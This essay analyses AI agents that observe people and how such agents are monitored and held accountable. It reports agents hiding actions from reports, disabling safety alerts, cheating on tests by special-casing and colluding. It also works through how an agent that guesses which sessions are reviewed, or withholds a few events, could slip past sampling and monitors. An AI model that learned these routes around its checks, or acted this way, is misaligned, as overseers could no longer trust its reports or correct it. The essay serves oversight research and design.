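*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents make mistakes. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network, including a multi-stage attack, and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. For each alert, an agent could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to close it or send it to an analyst. The researchers compared five ways of organising the investigation, from a single pass with a few searches to repeated self-checking. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

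The best approach, the single pass, wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst wrongly closed 70.2%. Nobody had given the agents a reason to hide anything, so error alone explains these closures.

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked at the wrong hour or the wrong machine. OpenAI found a similar mistake in how its own monitoring handled some alerts, Mediafax reports. If an agent had not obtained the information it wanted, the monitoring treated this as a sign that the agent had failed to get out, even though it had sent requests to outside services. Asking the agents to review their own work did not help. In one approach, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions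 but made 79 correct ones wrong.

These figures come from one simulated attack and an older model, and two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. An analyst who follows up one alert may uncover the whole intrusion, so missing 40% of the alerts does not mean missing 40% of attacks.

The results also do not show that analysts would be better off without an agent. The best approach sent them about 11% of all alerts, which included almost 60% of the attack alerts. A random 11% would be expected to include only about 11% of them. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that uses separate agents to propose, challenge and judge each decision, and requires stronger evidence to close an alert. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

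Monitoring agents often let people see more than they could before, but they can also make people less aware of what they have not checked. Analysts with a backlog of unread alerts know that they have not read them. If an agent has marked the same alerts harmless, the analysts may believe that somebody has checked them and stop looking for other ways to find out what is there.

#### What a clean sample rules out

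Reviewers can test an agent's selection by taking a random sample of what it withheld. Suppose the agent withholds 1,000,000 events as harmless, and reviewers examine 300 of them and find no error. If p is the share of withheld events that the agent should have escalated, the probability of finding no error in n random events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

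(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a sample of 300, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the agent's error rate were higher than that, at least 95% of such samples would contain an error. But 1% of a million is 10,000, so the clean sample still allows about 10,000 missed events. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

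A larger sample lowers the limit in proportion. The table assumes that a reviewer needs two minutes per event.

| Events reviewed, with no error found | Upper bound on the error rate | Missed events still possible | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10,000 hours |

To bound the misses at ten, reviewers would therefore need to find no errors in a sample of about 300,000 events, which would take five people roughly a year to review. The rule slightly overstates the work because the sample covers much of the archive and reviewers do not examine any event twice. An exact calculation gives about 259,000 events. If the million events contained ten errors, a sample of that size would miss all ten about 5% of the time (0.741¹⁰).

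The 95% level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that works for other levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 15,000 missed events.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the agent can't influence it or know it in advance. These assumptions may fail in practice. If the agent supplied the 300 events itself, or knew that reviewers only looked at Monday's events, the bound would not be valid. An agent that has learned what its overseers check could therefore undermine this safeguard too.

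The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, it doubles to 2%, or 20,000 events. The same rule is common in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summaries is unlikely to spot what they omit. The bound applies only to the archive the reviewers sampled and does not cover later events, especially if the operator has changed the model.

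Because attacks are rare, even a valid bound on the error rate among withheld events does not tell an overseer what share of attacks the agent missed. Suppose only 100 of the events the agent examined came from real attacks, and it withheld 40 of them, about the same share as the best approach of Tsegai and colleagues. The error rate in the archive would then be 0.004%, and a random sample of 300 events would have a 98.8% chance of containing none of the 40 errors.

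An agent that deliberately hid a single event would be even less likely to be caught, because a random sample of 300 would have a 0.03% chance of including that event. Although random sampling detects widespread error well, it rarely catches a few deliberate omissions.

Agents have left some of their own actions out of their reports. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that used test cryptocurrency without permission and omitted the spending from its report. The agent that turned off safety alerts on 3 October did not mention its order either. Someone who has only the report lacks the same information whether the omission was careless or deliberate.

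### Watching those who are meant to restrain power

Courts, regulators, journalists and political rivals restrain people in power from outside, and they need some privacy to do it. A journalist has to protect sources, and an inspector may need to arrive without warning. If people under scrutiny can use an AI agent to secretly observe this work, they can hide evidence, pressure a witness or act first. For this to happen, someone must have a motive, the agent must have the necessary access, and no other body must notice in time.

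The managers in variant C could ask the agent for a second list, naming employees who write to the health inspectorate or to reporters. If a nurse had complained, they could then move her to another ward before the inspectors came to interview her, and the agent would have followed its instructions exactly.

Governments have used surveillance against dissent without AI. In the opinion article *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat now*, Brown (2026) recalls COINTELPRO, the FBI operations that targeted Martin Luther King Jr. and two leading civil rights organisations in the 1960s. She writes that the surveillance served to intimidate and weaken their movements as well as to gather information. This example shows that the motive to weaken dissent through surveillance is real, but it also supports the objection that powerful people had the means to do so before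 AI agents existed.

AI agents make surveillance cheaper and reduce the number of people needed to carry it out. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot perfectly observe what those officials want or do. She argues that AI is eroding this protection by merging and analysing records that used to sit in separate systems, which lets illiberal leaders find and punish disloyal officials at scale. Her point also applies to the people who carry out surveillance. A large programme run by agents needs far fewer staff who might refuse to take part or talk to a journalist.

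There is little evidence that anyone already uses AI in this way. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency about a plan to use AI to look for staff messages hostile to Donald Trump or Elon Musk. The agency called the report "categorically false". Brookings also notes that the Department of Homeland Security has confirmed using digital tools to analyse visa applicants' social media posts, but these applicants do not oversee the department.

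Intelligence agencies could reveal the most about covert observation, but they disclose very little. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which focuses on the United Kingdom, had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and cryptic public statements. It concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to map relationships and identify targets, almost entirely in secret and with exemptions from many rules. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties when agencies conduct this surveillance. Secrecy makes abuse easier to conceal, but it is not evidence that abuse has occurred.

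Other warnings are about what could happen. According to 24 Chasa's *Агенти с AI дебнат в телефоните, предизвикват опасения за киберсигурността*, Udbhav Tiwari of Signal has said that governments could demand data that agents have collected on people's devices instead of breaking encryption. This danger is plausible for a journalist's source who trusts an encrypted app, since Muse could already read Signal messages on two kinds of device. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes a hypothetical scenario in which the FBI uses hundreds of AI personas to enter protesters' chat groups.

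Journalists and other outsiders can use agents too, but mostly on public data, while a government or an employer can deploy them on networks it controls. Easier observation therefore helps both groups, but it probably helps governments and employers more.

### Which arguments need a misaligned agent?

In the table, a mechanism is "observed" if real events outside a planned experiment show it, "supported by experiment" if a controlled test shows it, and "conjectural" if the argument for it is coherent but no known case shows the complete sequence.

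| Mechanism | The least it requires | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer does not know | Error or neglect | Observed for unauthorised access, though not for purely passive observation |
| The agent learns the checks | An agent that puts its task above the rules, or a person who exploits what it learned | Conjectural |
| The agent selects what people see | Error | Supported by experiment, with a few observed omissions |
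| The director watches the overseers | A self-interested operator | Observed without AI, conjectural with covert AI agents |

Misalignment would make the first three problems worse, but only learning the checks normally depends on it, and an agent with a strong drive to finish a task may learn them without being misaligned. Making agents perfectly obedient would largely solve that problem, but it would also give a self-interested operator a more dependable tool against courts and journalists.

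### From a local failure to a catastrophe

Most failures of this kind would stay local. If the hospital's agent hides an intrusion, the hospital may lose patient records, but a patient, an insurer or another hospital might notice and report it. A failure becomes catastrophic when it causes very widespread or irreversible harm before any remaining check can stop it. For that to happen, agents must have access to systems that can cause such harm, and several checks must fail together.

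Covert observation could cause several oversight checks to fail for the same reason. If three independent checks each miss a harmful action 10% of the time, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they share a cause of failure, all three can miss it up to 10% of the time. An agent that knows how all three checks work can choose an action that none of them covers, and an agent that selects the evidence for all three can mislead them at once.

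Agents may also make the same errors without coordinating. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, all five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts. Given how often each approach failed, all five would have missed only about nine if their errors had been independent. Combining the approaches still helped a great deal, since at least one of them caught each of the other 199 attack alerts. But all five ran on one model, and if a hospital, its insurer and its regulator all relied on that model, they would have less protection than they might expect from three separate checks.

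Harm that crosses organisations is harder to see in full. Arora told The Indian Express that when different companies' agents interact, no single company may be able to see the full chain of activity, and that good tools for doing so do not yet exist. Overseers have also relied on reading models' reasoning, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing".

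A government could cause a catastrophe without any technical failure. If it learned of every lawsuit, investigation and newspaper story in advance, it could stop them before they had any effect, including those about the surveillance itself. A hospital manager who tried this would still have to answer to a court, but a government that controlled the courts in this way might not have to answer to anyone and could then stay in power for a very long time.

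The incidents of 2026 were far from catastrophic. Hugging Face cut off its intruders before it knew who had sent them, and outsiders found other cases in public records that OpenAI's agents did not control. According to the OpenAI report, the company's production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A catastrophe would need agents with much wider access and, most likely, a combination of mechanisms. For example, an agent might know which events reviewers sampled and withhold only events they did not sample. Nobody has reported such a combination. Overseers would have more reason to expect it if agents built on one model supplied the evidence for every check on those agents.

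## Should an AI agent know when it is being watched?

An AI agent should probably know that people monitor it, but not which of its sessions they review. If it knew which sessions they review, it could behave well only in those. Keeping all monitoring secret would also prevent this, but outsiders can hardly check monitoring they know nothing about. A company could claim to watch its agents closely while reviewing almost none of their work, and a regulator would have no way to tell.

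### Recognising a test

Most of the research concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a study published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's own organisation. The researchers searched models' chains of thought for remarks that a conversation might be a test. Such remarks became more common in an experimental OpenAI model over one long run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. The rate rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one. This measures only what the model wrote, so the model may have become better at recognising tests, more inclined to mention them, or both.

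Later work supports this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that this kind of reasoning increased in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. A similar increase occurred outside OpenAI. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, discuss two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Mentions of being tested were roughly twice as frequent in the version with more training.

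A model can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in each model's activity. They then used this difference to sort new prompts, half from real conversations and half from a test of honesty. In the part of each model where the method worked best, it ranked a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a real one over 70% of the time (chance would be 50%). Differences in topic and style between test questions and ordinary chats may explain some of this result.

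Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model suspected a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would give one. The lack of such a sign is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise treats the very few remarks it found as a lower bound on how often models recognised a test.

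### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The strongest evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter that awareness. Hobbhahn reports that in the study by Apollo and OpenAI, models covertly misbehaved more when the researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in tests designed to tempt it.

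Other results are less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models act safely when they control robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But an obvious hazard could cause both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, but then decided that it was probably supposed to pour, and poured. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of such suspicion on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect varied in size and even direction between models.

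Evaluators cannot simply correct for an effect that varies this much. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one of the most advanced models because the model's output referred to being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

### Telling an agent about monitoring

Recognising a test is not quite the same as knowing that someone is watching, because a monitored agent may be doing real work. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested the effect of a notice directly. He gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range Anthropic model, 60 programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so any pass was a cheat. The model cheated by special-casing, or writing code that recognises a test and supplies the expected answer. Ghosh then repeated the tasks with a one-sentence notice added to the system prompt.

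| Added sentence, in substance | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| This session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Success on ordinary tasks hardly changed, although Ghosh used only 30 and could have missed a small loss. The plain rule worked best even though it mentioned no observer, so the notices may have worked by reminding the model what it was supposed to do, rather than by warning that it could be caught.

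Ghosh also checked whether the model would move its cheating out of sight. He told it that the session was recorded, but gave it an extra tool and falsely said that nobody recorded or reviewed its use. The model cheated on four tasks, compared with six when it had only the recording notice, and didn't use the supposedly private tool to write any of the four cheats. This is some evidence against the fear that agents behave well only while watched. But it concerns one model and a minor kind of cheating, and the experiment could easily have missed a smaller change in behavior.

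Telling agents that they are being monitored has had less effect elsewhere. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes market agents that were warned that their behaviour, their thoughts or both would be monitored. The warnings generally made collusion only slightly less severe. In one case, an agent colluded significantly more after being told that its thoughts would be monitored.

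A notice can also change an agent's style without improving its conduct. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between GPT-5.2 agents. The variety of the agents' vocabulary rose by about 25% over a debate when they believed human researchers were evaluating them, and by 22% when they believed an AI system was. An auditor who judged agents by their tone might mistake this for better behaviour.

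An AI agent may behave well only because it is being monitored. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that further training of a specially prepared model widened the gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance from 1–18 to 43–95 percentage points, depending on the task. Control models mostly developed no such gap. Nobody has shown how common this behaviour is in ordinary agents, but an overseer who sees only monitored sessions cannot rule it out.

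### Two monitors at OpenAI

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI checks its own coding agents' work. A monitor built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to people. By March 2026, the monitor had run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

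Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, this is one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. The rate of alerts is not a rate of misbehaviour, because many alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how much real misbehaviour the monitor misses. One agent that received an "Access is denied" error tried to disguise its attempts to get around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. The wording of its instructions had encouraged this. OpenAI changed the wording, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

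OpenAI said that the monitor covered more than 99.9% of this coding traffic, but high coverage of one kind of work doesn't mean that other kinds are covered. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

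A separate monitor checks agents that other companies build on OpenAI's Astra models through its API, the interface that connects their software to the models. It looks for agents that may have misread their instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, lists the requests it covers:

- It monitors all requests through the Responses API, and can stop the conversation if the request preserves context in one of three ways.
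- It does not monitor requests through the Chat Completions API, where other safety checks still apply.

Another OpenAI page, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, lists as monitored only the Responses API requests that preserve context. A customer who reads both pages may be unsure whether other requests are monitored.

OpenAI warns developers that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. It also runs after the agent acts, so the agent may have deleted files before the monitor stops it. The published list probably helps customers more than it could help an agent, because the customer normally chooses the API and can avoid Chat Completions if they need monitoring.

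### How much partial monitoring catches

Suppose the hospital monitors a random half of its agent's sessions, and the monitor catches 60% of the violations in them. The chance of catching any one violation is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of missing it is 0.7. If the agent commits five independent violations, each in a different session, the hospital catches at least one with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

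This is much better than 30%, but it holds only if the chances of catching each violation are independent. If all five violations occur in one session, the hospital monitors either all of them or none, so its chance of catching at least one is about 49% (0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵)).

The calculation fails if the agent can tell which sessions the hospital monitors and breaks rules only in the others. The hospital then catches none of the agent's violations. It could still truthfully report that it monitors half of all sessions and that its monitor caught 60% of planted violations.

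An agent gains from imperfect knowledge too. Let a be the probability that it judges correctly whether a session is covered, and suppose it breaks rules only when it thinks nobody is monitoring. The share of its violations that fall in monitored sessions is then 1 − a, and the chance of catching at least one of five is

1 − (1 − 0.6(1 − a))⁵.

| How often the agent judges correctly | Chance of catching at least one violation |
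|---|---|
| 50%, no better than guessing | 83% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 100% | 0% |

Any difference between covered and uncovered sessions, such as a slower response or an extra entry in a log, could help the agent judge.

The hospital could avoid the problem by monitoring every session. Even if the agent knew this, a monitor that misses 40% of violations would catch at least one of five 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), as long as its misses were independent. If the monitor always missed the same kind of violation, the agent could repeat it indefinitely. Many organisations can afford to monitor every session with an AI, but people can still review only a sample.

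### Disclosing existence but not timing

Telling an agent that monitoring exists reveals little, because models learn from public text that includes descriptions of monitoring, and a capable agent may assume it anyway. A notice may also improve the agent's behaviour, as it did in Ghosh's experiment. But an agent that knows about a monitor may interfere with it, as OpenAI's agents did in October, so the monitor should be out of the agent's reach. Telling the agent when monitoring occurs is far more dangerous, because the agent then falls in the last row of the table.

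Withholding the timing of monitoring is different from lying about it. Ghosh's false assurance about the private tool was useful in an experiment. But if developers routinely and falsely told agents that nobody was watching, agents might learn to disregard true statements about monitoring too, including the notices that now seem to work.

In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes "silent monitoring" for evaluations. A monitor outside the agent's control collects records of the agent's actions and network activity, and sends its findings only to the human evaluators. The agent receives no feedback that could reveal the monitoring. If the agent breaks a rule inside a safely contained test, the evaluators can let it continue and see what it does next. They must stop the test if it could affect real systems or people.

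Lu accepts that the agent may still recognise that someone is monitoring it, so the other controls have to work even if it changes its behaviour. Silent monitoring also takes more storage and more of the evaluators' time, and its findings do not correct the agent's behaviour during the test.

### What outsiders need to know

A company can keep the timing secret from its agents and still let outsiders judge the monitoring. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that companies

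- report what fraction of their models' output they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- report what fraction of simulated attacks their monitoring sends to human reviewers;
- report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers then escalate;
- report how long it takes to detect an attack;
- make the simulated attacks resemble the real ones they fear.

GovAI considers current reporting insufficient. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those flags pass later filters and reach a person. If, hypothetically, a monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filters discard half of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of the rest, only 36% of attacks are escalated. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught every case that employees reported independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

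Most of these figures would not help an agent work out whether its current session is covered, but the breakdown by type of deployment might. If a company announced that it monitored 99% of sessions on its central servers but only 5% of those on employees' own machines, an agent on an employee's laptop would have good reason to think that nobody was watching. The company could show that breakdown to an auditor and publish only the total, but it would do better to raise coverage on employees' machines to match its servers.

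### The users of a monitored agent

Monitoring an agent usually means reading what its users write. OpenAI's internal monitor reads the whole conversation, including the user's messages and the agent's tool outputs, according to IT Brief UK. If the hospital used a similar monitor and a pharmacist asked her assistant to improve a letter about her own illness, the monitor would read the letter, and an analyst might too if the monitor flagged the session.

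Whether this counts as surveillance of the pharmacist depends largely on what the findings are used for and who receives them. If they go only to the audit group, which uses them to correct the agent, the monitoring is directed at the agent, although Clarke's wider definition might still cover it. If her managers can search the same records to see who works slowly, they are watching her. Monitoring an agent can easily become surveillance of its user, because a monitor that detects breaches of company rules will also detect those the user requested.

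OpenAI argues, much as Posner did about the NSA's computers, that its internal monitor limits human access to conversations because people see only the interactions that appear problematic. That limit does little to protect the privacy of an employee whose agent made a mistake, since someone may then read her conversation even though she did nothing wrong.

Users can learn from OpenAI's help pages that monitoring exists, but they find out about a particular review mainly when it interrupts their work. OpenAI says that when the monitor pauses a chat, users can normally open its findings, compare them with what they wanted the agent to do, and in some cases let the agent continue. On a mobile phone or under a zero data retention arrangement, they may get no detailed explanation and be unable to resume the chat. Zero data retention protects users' privacy but leaves them with less information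 to contest a mistaken alert.

People who use another company's app may never see these pages. OpenAI advises developers to show the available information about a stopped request to the user or to the operator responsible for the task, so the user may learn of it only if the operator passes it on. The operator can also receive alerts on its own server, with identifiers for finding the session in its records. OpenAI cautions that a flag does not prove that the user violated a policy, but an employer could treat it as an accusation, particularly if the employee does not know about the alert and cannot explain what she asked for.

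The hospital should tell its staff that it monitors the assistants, what the monitor reads, who receives the findings and how long the hospital keeps them. It should not announce in advance which sessions analysts will read, because a staff member might tell the assistant. Once an analyst has read the pharmacist's session, the hospital can tell her, so that she can correct a mistake or object to how it has used her letter. Telling her will not help the assistant predict the next review if the hospital chooses sessions at random.

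## How can observing agents be made visible and answerable?

An operator can make an agent visible by having it identify itself, checking its actions as they happen, and keeping records that others can inspect. These measures inform different people, and those whose data the agent reads often learn nothing from any of them. Some observation, such as a search for an intruder, has to stay secret for a time. The operator can still publish the rules for such searches in advance and let an independent reviewer check that it follows them.

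*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get this information. It focuses on companies that run agents for users, because these companies can already see the agents' inputs and outputs.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier shows the other party in an interaction that an AI agent is involved, and sometimes which one. It can be a sentence in a chat, a watermark in an image or a line of text in a request to a website. Its designer has to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent or only shows that an agent is involved. Chan and colleagues would also attach an "agent card", which could list the agent's user, developer, tools and goal. An accurate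 card for the agent in variant C would mention the list of job-seekers, but this would help the staff only if they could read the card.

On the web, the simplest identifier is the user-agent string, a short text naming the visiting program. Any program can send any string, so a website's owner needs something to check it against, such as a published list of the addresses the agent connects from. A cryptographic signature is stronger because an impostor can't produce a valid one without the secret key held by the company running the agent. The company's software uses that key to sign each request, and the website checks the signature with a matching key that the company publishes.

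Staufer and colleagues found such signatures in only one of the 30 products in their index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and stable identifiers and address ranges in seven. They relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some agents may identify themselves without their makers mentioning it. The index covers the period to the end of 2025, and the numbers may have risen since. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has been drafting a common way for automated visitors to sign their requests.

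Companies disagree about whether an agent acting for a person should have to identify itself. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for someone. On this view, they need not obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison is fair when a user wants one page, but less convincing when an agent reads ten thousand pages overnight. Without an identifier, the website's owner may be unable to tell the two apart.

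A valid signature shows that a visitor is an agent, but unsigned visitors may also be agents. A request also identifies only the last program to handle it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents had public web services fetch pages for them. Even if OpenAI had signed everything its agents sent, the websites would have received those services' identifiers.

Identifiers do not reveal an agent to the party it observes if it sends that party no traffic. They would not make any of the hospital's four agents visible to the staff, because all four read copies or stored records. At most, a distinctive account name would help the hospital find an agent's queries in its own systems.

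### Real-time monitoring

In real-time monitoring, software or a person checks an agent's actions as they happen and alerts the company that runs the agent, or the provider of a tool the agent uses, in time to stop an action. Normally, no one tells the observed party. Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring doesn't require stored records, just as a messaging service can filter out abuse without keeping the conversations. They also suggest holding an unusually large action until the user approves it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

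They expect monitoring to work best for clear rules, such as a ban on a particular tool. In variant D, a monitor could alert the audit group as soon as the agent opened its logs, but only if somebody had thought to make a rule against that.

Reading is harder to judge as it happens than paying or deleting, because the agents in variants B and C open the same messages and differ only in what they report. A monitor that follows one agent can miss coordination among several. Monitoring can also fail if an agent turns off the alerts, as one of OpenAI's agents did in October, or if nobody responds to them.

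### Logs that an agent cannot secretly change

Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, mainly for later investigation. Investigators can use them to find harm that emerges too slowly for a monitor to notice, but only if someone keeps the logs long enough, which may be long after the agent has stopped running. The company that runs the agent and the provider of each tool can both keep logs, so investigators can compare them. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 products they studied show users detailed traces of the agent's actions, and six show only a summary of its reasoning.

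A log that an agent can edit is weak evidence about that agent, as the falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face attack showed. The log is safer if a separate party holds it, or at least holds enough information to detect a change.

A common technique for this is a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different fingerprint. If eᵢ is the latest log entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function, the new fingerprint is

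hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point. Suppose entry 4,000 shows that the hospital's agent opened the audit logs, and someone later deletes it. The fingerprints from that entry onward would no longer match the log. The person who deleted it could recompute them to make the hospital's copy look consistent again. But if the system had been sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every ten minutes, the recomputed fingerprints would not match the auditor's copies.

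The auditor can hold the fingerprints without seeing the entries, so the arrangement adds little privacy risk. An agent with write access could still change entries made since the last fingerprint was sent. Fingerprints also can't correct an entry that was false from the start or supply one that was never made. The file server should therefore record which files the agent opens, rather than relying on the agent to report them.

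Researchers depended on records outside OpenAI's control to reconstruct how its agents had used a dormant German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. The agents had posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have chosen. The network addresses were somewhat better evidence of who ran the agents, as 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, but anyone can rent computers there too. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their report.

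That investigation succeeded because posting leaves traces on someone else's system. When an agent only reads, its operator has to create the record and store it where the operator can't change or delete it.

All three measures are harder to apply when people run agents on their own computers. Chan notes in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a shorter article for GovAI, that such users may not bother with the precautions, and that self-monitoring does not prevent deliberate misuse. Cloud companies could watch for very large deployments, and a bank could require a signature from any agent that uses its services. Neither measure would reveal that a hospital was using a model on its own server to read its staff's messages.

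### Signal's and Apple's restrictions

App makers and operating system companies can restrict agents without the cooperation of the agents' operators. Signal and Apple both announced such restrictions in the week of 16 November 2026, the same week that Reuters reported on Muse's access to Signal messages. When Signal blocked Microsoft's Recall in 2025, it warned that agents with pervasive permissions could break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and operating systems.

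On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stop Apple's Siri AI from reading messages off the screen. On Android, Signal turns on its existing screen protection when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Signal chose detection because on many versions of Android, apps cannot reliably detect a screenshot attempt once screenshots are off, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* explains. Users can turn the protection off. iPhone users can also pause it for ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*.

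Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the protections incomplete. An agent can still take messages from notifications, as Muse did on Android, or from files on the device. Signal can't reliably block screenshots on a Mac, so it advises Mac users to exclude the app from Siri manually. That doesn't stop other companies' agents. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out that if the other person in a conversation has switched the protection off, an agent on that person's device can read both sides.

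Signal therefore wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give apps a documented way to opt out of AI access to their screens, files and notifications without losing their core functions. It also wants better documentation, since its developers spent months working out what Android and iOS do with app data, according to Help Net Security. An opt-out would help someone like the Meta employee's sister, who had no control over the settings on the employee's phone. If Signal excluded agents by default, her messages would have some protection on both phones.

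An opt-out that lets apps block agents would be difficult to design. Screen readers for blind people use the same accessibility functions as agents, so the operating system would have to tell them apart. A large company could also use the opt-out to keep rivals' agents away from its apps, with privacy as the excuse.

Apple warned in October about apps that ask for Full Disk Access, a permission to read almost everything on a Mac. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* quotes Apple as saying that this access can also compromise "the privacy of the people users are communicating with". A test version of Apple's next Mac update, macOS 27.3, then split another broad permission into Accessibility, which is for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, which is for programs that control other apps.

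International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that the override lets a user allow an agent to work with Mail but not Messages, and require it to ask each time. A menu bar symbol shows when one app is controlling another. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that Full Disk Access remains available behind a screen warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app.

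*Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages*, a Reuters report in The Korea Times, says that Apple's update effectively closed the route Muse had used on the Mac, but added permissions with similar capabilities and more warnings. Existing permissions remain valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), so a user who gave an agent broad access last summer must remember to withdraw it. The update was not due for public release until December.

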